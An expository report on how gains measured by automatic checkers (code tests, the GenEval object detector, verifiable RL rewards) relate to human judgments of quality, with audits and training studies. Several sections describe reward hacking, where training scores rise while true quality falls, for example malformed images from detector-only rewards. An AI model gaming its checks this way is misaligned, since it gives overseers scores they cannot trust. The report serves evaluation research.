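# How gains on automatically checkable skills transfer to overall quality as people judge it

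## The question and three ways to measure transfer

Developers increasingly train and score AI systems on things a program can check, such as whether an image contains four giraffes, whether code passes its tests, or whether the final answer to a math problem is right. The people who use the output judge it as a whole. The question of transfer is whether a gain on the checked part raises, lowers, or does not change how they rate the whole. Two coding tasks show why the answer is not obvious.

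The first comes from METR's *Research Update* of August 2025. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave tasks from large open-source projects to an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, so that a family emoji, which a computer stores as several symbols, counts as one. The agent's function passed all 26 test cases that came with the human developer's own solution, but METR's reviewer judged the work unfit to merge into the project's code. The agent had not written adequate tests of its own, its documentation and formatting fell short of the project's standards, and its code was long-winded and did not use a function the project already had for part of the job. METR estimated that fixing the work would take about 15 minutes.

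The second task has the opposite problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 coding tasks from real Python projects, graded by hidden tests. In one, the model must make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't give that name. A model that solves the problem but names its function something else gets an import error and fails before any test checks what the code does, even though a person reading the fix would have no reason to reject it.

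A *checkable subskill* is a part of a task whose success a program can determine without a person, such as passing tests. The *checker* is the program or model that scores it. *Holistic quality* is people's judgment of how well the whole output serves its purpose, expressed as a rating, a comparison or a decision such as merging code.

Some checkers are trained models, and these can fail in ways that a test suite cannot. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests image generators with an object detector, a model that finds and labels the things in a picture. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a dining table, made by a 2025 image generator, in which the detector fails to find the table. The detector had learned from photographs that mostly show tables from above, with chairs or people around them.

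A failed check is evidence that a solution is wrong, while a pass means only that the check found none of the faults it looks for (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). The type-hint task suggests that a failure is evidence of a wrong solution only if the checker is sound.

### Training on what a program can check

Low cost explains most of the appeal of automatic checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with such checks, points out that a program gives the same output the same score every time, instantly and for almost nothing. Flattery doesn't affect the score. Tests can also be reused on every later model without anyone reading the code it writes. Human opinion is slow, costs money for each output, and varies from one rater to the next. The guide recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended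 helpfulness mostly cannot be checked.

The usual way to train on such scores is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. For each of many problems, the model writes answers and the checker scores them, typically with a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that answers like the rewarded ones become more likely. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works in much the same way but gets its scores from a *preference model*, which is trained on human choices to predict which output people would prefer. These scores are predictions of human judgments, not human judgments themselves.

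RLVR removes that stand-in, along with most of what it was there to capture. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that verifiable rewards usually cover only a narrow notion of quality and do not directly encode helpfulness, tone or style. The emoji function would have earned full reward for passing its tests, whether or not it was documented.

RLVR usually includes one indirect safeguard, the *KL penalty* (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Training compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version and penalizes it for making answers likely that were unlikely under the starting version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, for human-feedback training, that the starting version already writes fluently and follows instructions, and that without the penalty a model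 can collapse onto a few narrow, high-scoring answers. So the penalty protects unchecked qualities only by keeping the model near a version that had them. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that a term that prevents incoherent output also limits how far the model can move, even when the move would be an improvement.

*Reward hacking* is a rise in the training score while what the score is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also proves that the information available during RLVR is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a faulty checker accepts, so someone has to audit a share of the outputs by other means. If the reward can't reveal errors in what the checker tests, it can hardly reveal a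 decline in qualities the checker doesn't test, so people have to be asked about those.

### Collecting judgments from people

The simplest way to collect people's judgments is to ask yes/no questions. Kamath and colleagues had three people look at each image and say whether it matched the prompt and whether it was of good quality, with well-formed objects. They asked about quality only to help raters keep the two judgments separate, and compared just the answers about matching with the checker. The majority vote decided each case, and all three raters agreed in 85.1% of cases. For a harder set of prompts, the raters instead ticked off *atoms*, which are the individual checkable elements of an image prompt, such as an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms.

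Human scores of this kind show whether the checker's answers were correct. A rater can mark every atom as satisfied in a picture that nobody would want to use, so these scores do not measure overall quality.

Comparisons come closer to an overall verdict. On the website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The designers chose comparisons because it is hard to make thousands of strangers apply the same grading scale. To turn the votes into ratings they use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a number and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two numbers:

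P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two ratings and e is about 2.718. If A is rated 1.5 and B is rated 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning a vote. If a third model, C, is rated −0.5, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that best match all the votes.

This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding ten to every rating leaves every prediction unchanged. Bradley–Terry ratings therefore show which of two models people prefer but not whether either is good, and subtracting a rating from a percentage of passed tests would be meaningless.

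A decision to accept or reject is closest to actual use. METR's reviewers checked each piece of code for faults in core function, test coverage, documentation, formatting, and other aspects of code quality, and one fault was enough for rejection. This standard is demanding. It is also coarse, because code that needs 15 minutes of tidying gets the same zero as code that does nothing useful. Maintainers also reject some human-written code, so the rejection rate for AI code needs to be compared with the rate for human code.

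The same caution applies to every method here. People disagree with one another, and a checker that disagrees with some of them is not necessarily wrong. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Ghosh and colleagues collected five people's annotations on each of 1,200 images. Their checker agreed with people 83% of the time, which sounds mediocre until one learns that the people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five raters gave the same verdict, the checker matched them in 91% of cases. The remaining 9% is harder to excuse. For written answers, Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time. (Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all yes/no questions, so such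 figures start from a higher floor than zero.)

The choice of rating task can also change which model ranks higher. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people judge how well images from four generators matched their prompts, using four rating tasks. Raters scored an image from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt it got right, answered yes/no questions about its parts, or chose between two images side by side. On prompts from existing collections, Google's Imagen ranked below Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the five-point scale and the word marking, but above it with the yes/no questions and the side-by-side choice. On a second set of prompts, which the researchers designed skill by skill, Imagen ranked higher on all four tasks. Even on prompts where raters agreed well, ratings of single images predicted the side-by-side choice only about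 70% of the time.

Raters in that study agreed with each other most on the word marking and the yes/no questions, and less on the side-by-side choice. This complicates measuring holistic quality, because the most repeatable human judgments are the ones most like a checklist.

### Level gap, trend gap and training effect

Suppose we have two scores on the same percentage scale, one from an automatic checker and one from people. We could compute three things from them.

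The *level gap* is the difference between the score a checker gives a system and the score people give it at the same point in time. The *trend gap* is the difference between how fast the two scores rise across successive models. The *training effect* is how much training a given model on the checker's score changes its overall quality. Transfer is full if people's scores rise by as many points as the checker's, and absent if people's scores do not change.

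The invented figures below show why one of these measures can't be inferred from another. They give the percentage of outputs that pass the checker and the percentage that people accept, for an older and a newer model. In this example, training on the checker's score is the only thing that changed between "before" and "after".

| Invented model | Checker score | Score from people | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
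| Older, before training | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Older, after training | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Newer, before training | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| Newer, after training | 80 | 75 | 5 |

The older model has a large level gap and full transfer. Its checker score is 30 points above the raters' score both before and after training, and training raised both scores by 20 points. If the raters had accepted 30 points more in each row, the level gap would disappear and the training effect would still be 20 points. Training on the checker did not improve the newer model in the raters' judgment, although its checker score looks far more trustworthy, with a gap of only five points in either direction.

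Between the two finished models, the checker score rose from 70 to 80 and the human score from 40 to 75, so the trend gap is 25 points in favour of the human score. The whole human gain came from a better starting model, but someone who saw only these figures might conclude that training on the checker works very well. If the newer model's human score were 50 in both rows, the trend gap would disappear, the level gap would return to 30, and the training effect would still be zero.

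The level gap may stay steady. METR suggested that agents might improve on the softer requirements of code as fast as they improve on core function while still lagging behind, and that the trend may be more useful to know than any single measurement.

Trends are also hard to interpret because people's standards can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose within the same voters, so changes in who voted do not explain the increase. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so people had become harder to satisfy without changing their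 minds about which model was better.

If raters judge each new model in the year of its release, a rising standard can produce a trend gap even when the outputs improved as fast as the checker's scores indicate. One remedy is to have the same raters judge old and new outputs together. Kamath and colleagues came close to this by collecting ratings for eight image generators, released over about three years, in a single study. Checkers can also become outdated. *Benchmark drift* is the growing disagreement between a fixed automatic checker and human judgment as the systems it scores change. The undetected dining table is a small example.

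Neither gap measures the training effect, even with carefully collected ratings, because successive models differ in size, data and much else besides the checker's reward. Isolating the reward's effect requires an experiment that trains two copies of the same model, one with the reward and one without it, and keeps everything else equal. People then judge both copies without knowing which is which.

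Even gains on automatically checkable skills need careful measurement. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran published comparisons under matched conditions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that several well-known gains shrank substantially or disappeared. In some of the original comparisons, the RLVR model had more attempts per problem than the baseline, and in some, the test problems may have been in the training data.

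## GenEval scores compared with human ratings of images

GenEval tests whether an image generator's pictures contain what the written prompt asks for. Developers have reported GenEval scores for many of the best-known generators since 2023. The checker has stayed the same while the generators have improved a great deal, so researchers can compare its scores with people's judgments across several generations of models.

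### How GenEval scores an image

Ghosh and colleagues wrote six kinds of template and filled them with object names, colours, numbers and positions to make 553 prompts. The objects come from the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Category | Prompts | What the picture must show |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | One named object |
| Two objects | 99 | Two different objects |
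| Counting | 80 | Two, three or four of one object |
| Colours | 94 | One object in a given colour |
| Position | 100 | One object above, below, left or right of another |
| Attribute binding | 100 | Two objects, each in its own colour |

To check an image generated from the prompt "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", GenEval uses Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO. The detector marks each object it recognises with a box, an outline and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval drops detections below 0.3, and the image fails if no bus or no microwave remains. For counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many objects when a picture contains several of the same kind.

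To check colour, the program then crops the picture to the bus, paints everything outside the bus's outline grey and passes the result to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. CLIP scores "a photo of a green bus" and the same caption with each of the other candidate colours, and the program takes the colour in the best-fitting caption as the colour of the bus. The program repeats these steps for the microwave. To check position, it compares only the centres of the two objects' boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart before one object counts as "left of" or "above" the other.

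An image passes only if every element is right. GenEval averages the passes within each category and then averages the six categories.

Some of GenEval's weaknesses were known from the start. If an object has holes, the background shows through and can cause the colour check to give the wrong result. The detector can put overlapping objects of the same kind in one box, and it performs poorly on clip art. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the two objects' boxes overlap heavily.

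Even so, the checker's 83% agreement with people was higher than the 80% for CLIPScore, the alternative at the time, which reduces the fit between prompt and picture to a single number. On counting prompts, GenEval was 22 points ahead. Two thirds of the images came from two generators of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and the rest were existing web images that matched the prompts, so the 83% measures how well the detector handled pictures from that period.

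### The audit of 2025

Kamath and colleagues checked whether the agreement had lasted. They made one image per prompt with each of eight generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025). For the six newer models, they made a second set from prompts that a language model had expanded into detailed descriptions, a step many recent generators rely on. Three raters judged each image against the original short prompt. Each of the 14 sets had 553 images, which gave 23,226 annotations in total.

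In the table, "difference" is the human score minus the GenEval score, so a positive number means GenEval scored the model too low. Rounding accounts for discrepancies of 0.1.

| Model | People | GenEval | Difference | People, rewritten | GenEval, rewritten | Difference, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
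| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

GenEval scores were within about 3 points of human ratings for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. One might have expected the opposite from an old benchmark, since developers have had years to tune new models for it. People ranked Gemini first on both the original and the rewritten prompts, while GenEval ranked it third on the original prompts, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, and fourth of six on the rewritten ones.

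From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini, the GenEval score rose by 30.6 points and the human score rose by 50.6, so GenEval understated the progress by 20 points. Rising standards among raters cannot explain this gap, because the ratings of old and new images come from the same study.

The checker's error also hid how little was left to measure. With rewritten prompts, Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini all scored between 94.8% and 96.7% when people judged the images. The checker gave Gemini 82.1%, which suggested 18 points of room for improvement when there were only about 3. Papers that report GenEval results typically claim gains of 2 or 3 points over earlier models, much less than the checker's error. Researchers still use GenEval. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly checks and refines an image while making it, has a GenEval score of 0.94. That is 12 points above Gemini's checker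 score with rewritten prompts, but human ratings on the same prompts could put it at most 3.3 points ahead, since Gemini already scores 96.7%.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to benchmark drift, meaning that the generated pictures changed while the detector stayed the same. In one of their examples, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector identified the toothbrush as a bird. In COCO's photographs, toothbrushes tend to appear in bathrooms and hands, while things in the sky tend to be birds.

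Part of the gap, though, would appear even if the detector were exactly as accurate as before. Suppose a checker is wrong about a fixed share *e* of images, whether the images are good or bad, and people accept a share *h* of them. The checker then passes h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e, which falls short of the human score by

e(2h − 1)

Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out when people accept about half the images, but when people accept nearly all of them, almost every error is a wrong failure, which lowers the score. At the 17% error rate implied by 83% agreement, the formula gives −2.6 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 14.7 for Gemini. The audit found −2.4 and 17.7. If the error rate is 9%, as on the images where Ghosh and colleagues' raters were unanimous, the formula gives only 7.8 points for Gemini, and drift would have to account for more of the 17.7.

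Drift seems real. People gave Qwen-Image and Gemini nearly the same score on the original prompts, so with a fixed error rate, GenEval would score both about equally far below the human ratings. Its score was 17.7 points below for Gemini but 11.0 for Qwen-Image. Something about Gemini's images makes the detector err more often. But a growing difference between two averages is weak evidence of drift by itself, so an audit of a checker should also count its errors on individual images.

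A checker can of course err upwards as well, and developers who train a model directly on GenEval's checks give it every opportunity to.

All the human scores above measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Raters were told to count a picture of two dogs as a match even though one of the dogs had two faces. So 96.7% means that people could find what the prompt asked for in nearly every picture, but it doesn't show whether they would have wanted the pictures.

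### From atoms to whole prompts

Kamath and colleagues built a harder successor, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. Half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO, counts go up to seven, and relations include verbs such as "chasing". One ten-atom prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

Raters marked each atom as right or wrong on half of the prompts. One rater per image was enough, because three raters agreed completely in 91% of cases in a pilot study. The atom-level score is the share of atoms that are right, and the prompt-level score is the share of images in which every atom is right. Gemini scored 84.4% on atoms and 31.0% on prompts. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts scored highest on both, with 85.3% and 35.8%.

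These numbers are for the same pictures. If each atom had an 84.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, all *n* atoms in a prompt would be right with probability 0.844ⁿ. The table compares this probability with what raters found for Gemini.

| Atoms in the prompt | Predicted (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 58 |
| 4 | 51 | 58 |
| 5 | 43 | 42 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 7 | 31 | 18 |
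| 8 | 26 | 20 |
| 9 | 22 | 12 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Average | 36 | 31 |

Multiplication therefore accounts for most of the drop from 84% to 31%. The prediction fits well up to six atoms and is too high after that. Each observed figure is based on about 50 images, so a single row could easily be off by 5 points, but the observed figures for all four of the longest prompt lengths are below the prediction.

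One reason is that some atoms are harder than others. Gemini got 99% of objects right, 91% of attributes, and only about 70% of counts and positions. The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has two objects, two attributes, two counts and a position. The average rate for these seven atoms is 84%, but multiplying their rates gives a 28% chance of getting them all right, slightly less than the 31% in the table. Raters found that 18% of images at this length were fully correct. The remaining gap suggests that an atom is harder to get right when the picture has many others, so a model is worse at drawing the right number of cows when it also has to draw bicycles.

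Because of this arithmetic, equal gains on atoms can produce very different gains on whole prompts. Stable Diffusion XL beat version 2.1 by 11.6 points on atoms but by only 1.8 points on prompts, while Qwen-Image beat Bagel by 10.3 points on atoms and 10.8 on prompts. Someone who looked only at prompt scores would have concluded that the earlier improvement was negligible, though it was the larger of the two on atoms. The same gain on atoms also raises prompt scores more when atom accuracy is already high. To get 90% of ten-atom prompts right, a model would need to get about 99% of atoms right.

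### Replacing the detector with questions

GenEval 2 replaces the object detector used for automatic scoring with a vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. The earlier methods TIFA and VQAScore also use such a model. In TIFA, a language model writes questions about the prompt, and the score is based on how many are answered correctly. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and its score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

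Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues' method, combines the two. It asks one question for each atom, using templates so that no atom goes missing, and records the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer. It then averages the probabilities in one of two ways:

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In Flux's picture for the bicycles-and-cows prompt, the colour, the material, both objects and the position were right, and each got a probability of 0.99. Both counts were wrong and got probabilities close to zero. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, about the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is 0.01, because a factor near zero makes the whole product small, just as one wrong atom fails the whole prompt.

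Kamath and colleagues compared the methods with human judgments by calculating how often each one scores a correct image above an incorrect one (AUROC, on which guessing gets 50%). Soft-TIFA reached 94.5% with a geometric mean and 93.0% with an arithmetic mean, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. These differences are small. Stronger evidence for Soft-TIFA is that it lost less accuracy with older question-answering models. When a model from August 2024 replaced the one from September 2025, VQAScore fell to 87.0%, while Soft-TIFA's geometric mean fell only to 93.0%. VQAScore got worse on images from generators released after the question-answering model, and Soft-TIFA declined less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that narrow questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar pictures, but they warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift, given more time.

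AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so a method can order images well while scoring all of them too high. The arithmetic mean is close to the human atom-level score (82.8 against 84.4 for Gemini). The geometric mean, which is meant to estimate whole-prompt success on GenEval's successor, is higher than the human prompt-level score for all eight models (44.6 against 31.0 for Gemini). The formula makes this likely, because an image with nine atoms at a probability of 1 and a tenth at 0.1 scores 0.79, although a person would probably fail it. The original GenEval, by contrast, underrated the newest model.

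Some researchers now add a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which presents a training method for image generators, reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official judge and an unrelated vision-language model that answers the same questions. This can reveal that a generator has overfitted to one judge, but it can't reveal a defect that none of the questions cover.

### Compositional scores and public preference

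Public arenas measure people's preferences more directly, by having them vote on anonymous images as they vote on answers in Chatbot Arena. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes these votes as the closest available proxy for user satisfaction.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. It uses 801 prompts that are hard to satisfy but easy to verify, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. To check an image, a vision-language model draws boxes or lines on it, and a program then counts the dice or extends the needle. The verdicts matched those of people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 of the harder questions, agreement was 91.5% with the drawing step and 68.4% when the model answered from the picture alone.

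Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between these scores and people's ratings in three public arenas. Nano Banana Pro, a later Google model than the one in the GenEval audit, is a conspicuous exception. It fully satisfied 23.9% of the prompts, while no other dedicated image generator got above 15.1%, yet it ranks only in the middle in all three arenas.

That is unlikely to be due to who happened to vote, since three arenas show the same result and arena results seem to be reproducible. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes a private arena that the developers of an image generator built to imitate LMArena, a large public arena. Ratings in the two arenas correlated at 0.986 and put the models in the same order.

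A correlation across models is also less informative than it looks, because good developers tend to improve everything at once. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 generators with a judge model trained on annotations by 80 art-school graduates. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between the generators' rankings on prompt match and aesthetics is about 0.95. The same judge model gave both scores, which may exaggerate the agreement. Still, with rankings this similar, almost any test of prompt match will appear to predict what people like, even if showing the right number of objects adds nothing to a picture's appeal.

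Automatic scores match human judgment less well on pairs of images than on rankings of models. In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts compare pairs of images from 16 models, judging prompt match and aesthetics separately. Scores from a checklist of yes/no questions ranked the models on prompt match much as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But when the checklist scores favoured one image in a pair, they agreed with the experts only 66% of the time. A judge model that assessed the image as a whole did somewhat better, at 71%. Liang and colleagues say this is because an image can satisfy every question and still look unnatural or make no sense as a whole.

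The results are worse for preference models. Across the 16 generators, the rankings from HPSv2 and HPSv3, two versions of a widely used preference model, both correlated at just 0.24 with the experts' ranking on aesthetics. For ImageReward, another preference model, the correlation was 0.05. A rise in one of these scores is therefore poor evidence that people would find the images more attractive.

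An automatic judge's method of rating images may matter as much as the qualities it rates. *GenArena* (2026) compares two automatic rankings of image-editing models with LMArena's public ranking. The correlation was 0.36 when GPT-4.1 scored each image separately and 0.86 when a small open model chose between pairs of images. Both the judge and the method changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing between pairs, but the smaller model's ranking was closer to people's.

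Correctness and appeal differ most clearly in Hu and colleagues' tests of two OpenAI language models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which drew pictures by writing code. Astra fully satisfied 40.5% of the prompts, far more than Nano Banana Pro, but its pictures scored lower for aesthetics, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.08. OpenAI's image generator, GPT-Image-2.5, satisfied only 14.9% of the prompts but scored 5.51 for aesthetics. GPT-4.1 gave the aesthetic scores, so they too are a stand-in for people's opinions.

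Hu and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, without changing the image generator. The share of prompts the generator fully satisfied rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Much of the score from this checker depends on working out what the picture should contain, which a language model can do before anything is drawn.

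## Training an image model on GenEval's own checks

GenEval's errors matter more when developers use its results as a training reward, because training makes high-scoring pictures more common whether or not people would accept them. Such training is also the clearest way to measure a training effect in image generation, since researchers can compare the same generator before and after training. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on GenEval's checks. Other researchers have since tested the trained model, and one of them had people label its pictures.

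### How Flow-GRPO turns checks into training

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts from random noise and removes it in steps, normally 40. No randomness is added after that, so the starting noise determines the whole picture. Reinforcement learning needs more variety, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same. It also uses only 10 steps during training, which makes the pictures rougher, but training runs more than four times as fast and reaches the same reward.

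Liu and colleagues built the training prompts from GenEval's templates and left out every test prompt, including versions that differ only in the order of the objects. They focused on the skills the model was weak at, with seven position prompts and five counting prompts for every three that specify a colour for each of two objects.

For each prompt the model makes 24 images, and the checker scores each one. On counting prompts the reward is

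r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_ref is the number of objects in the prompt and N_gen is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image earns 1 when the detector finds four, 0.75 when it finds three or five, and 0.5 when it finds two or six. The benchmark itself would fail all of these except the first. On position and colour prompts, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour.

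Flow-GRPO then compares each image with the others in its group. The *advantage* of image i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four images in a group earn rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the first image more likely and the steps that led to the last one less likely. If all the images in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A cap on the size of each update keeps any single group from changing the model too much.

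The KL penalty takes a simple form here. At every step, the trained model and a frozen copy of the original each predict how the picture should change, and the penalty grows with the squared difference between the two predictions:

penalty at step t = β × c(t) × ‖v_trained − v_original‖²

The predictions are v_trained and v_original, c(t) depends on the step and the amount of added noise, and β sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for GenEval.

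### The same score with and without the penalty

Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, well above OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.84. The position score rose from 0.24 to 0.99 and the counting score from 0.50 to 0.95. Some of the rise comes from a quirk in the scoring code used for training, which swaps the red and blue channels in the pictures it sends to the detector. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) rescored the models from before and after training with GenEval's official code and still found a very large gain, from 0.68 to 0.94.

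Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the KL penalty, and it reached 0.95 too. They then compared all three models on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts mostly unrelated to GenEval's templates.

| Measure | Original | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
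| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

DeQA rates visible flaws such as distortion and damaged texture, and Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive a picture is. The last three are preference models. Every quality measure fell without the penalty, whereas only DeQA and Aesthetic Score fell with it, both slightly, and the three preference scores held steady or rose. Two models with the same GenEval score can therefore make pictures of very different quality.

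The result was similar when Liu and colleagues rewarded the model for correctly writing requested words in the picture, which a text-reading program can check. Accuracy rose about as much with the penalty (from 0.59 to 0.92) as without it (to 0.93), but DeQA stayed at 4.06 with the penalty and fell to 3.66 without it.

The training curves show that the model trained with the penalty eventually reaches the same reward as the model trained without it and keeps its picture quality, though it needs more training to get there. This suggests that the penalty does more than slow training down, and that stopping early would not do as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the penalty, reward hacking still occurs on some prompts.

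All five quality measures are scores from models rather than ratings by people. In WeGenBench, ImageReward's ranking of 16 generators was almost unrelated to experts' ranking on aesthetics, so the rise in ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.03 is weak evidence that people would prefer the trained model's pictures. The evidence that quality drops without the penalty is stronger, because all five measures fell and the damage is visible in the paper's sample pictures.

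### Gains beyond the training prompts

A model could reach 0.95 by learning only the objects and templates in its training prompts. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others. Its score on the new objects rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When they trained on counts of two to four, accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The model had learned something about counting, although it still got more than half of these prompts wrong.

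T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and looser wording, shows how far the gains spread. These scores are for the model with the penalty.

| Skill | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the flat picture (2D-spatial) | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth (3D-spatial) | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Counting | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Relations other than position | 0.315 | 0.320 |
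| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The model improved by far the most at placing objects left, right, above or below one another, which was the most common task in the training prompts. Shape also improved, although GenEval never checks it. Texture got slightly worse.

Bhatnagar found a likely reason for this pattern by having one model start a picture and another finish it. On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, the trained model drew the first 8 of the 40 steps and the original model drew the other 32. This kept 89% of the gain, compared with 30% when the order was reversed. The early steps settle the coarse arrangement of a picture, so training seems to have mostly changed where things go. That would also explain why texture, which takes shape later, hardly changed.

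The penalty may improve accuracy on new prompts as well as picture quality. Bhatnagar's automatic judges rated a model trained without it as less accurate on a fresh set of prompts.

### A detector as the only reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, report a worse result with a different generator, Janus-Pro. They trained it for about 3,000 steps, using the score from the object detector Grounding DINO as the reward. The detector's score rose steadily, but the score from HPS, a preference model, fell, as did Aesthetic Score and DeQA.

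The pictures became simpler, with the requested object in the middle and little around it, as one would expect when the reward depends on how easily a detector can find things. Many were also malformed. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. A detector that recognises a racket from its general appearance can still give a bent one a high score.

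They tested the detector on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people had judged clean and one with visible faults. It gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Other reward models weren't much better. Counting a tie as half a point, ImageReward picked the clean picture 68% of the time, UnifiedReward 65%, DeQA 51% and Aesthetic Score 42%, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues used these four models to check whether Flow-GRPO had damaged its pictures, so their check could have missed malformed objects.

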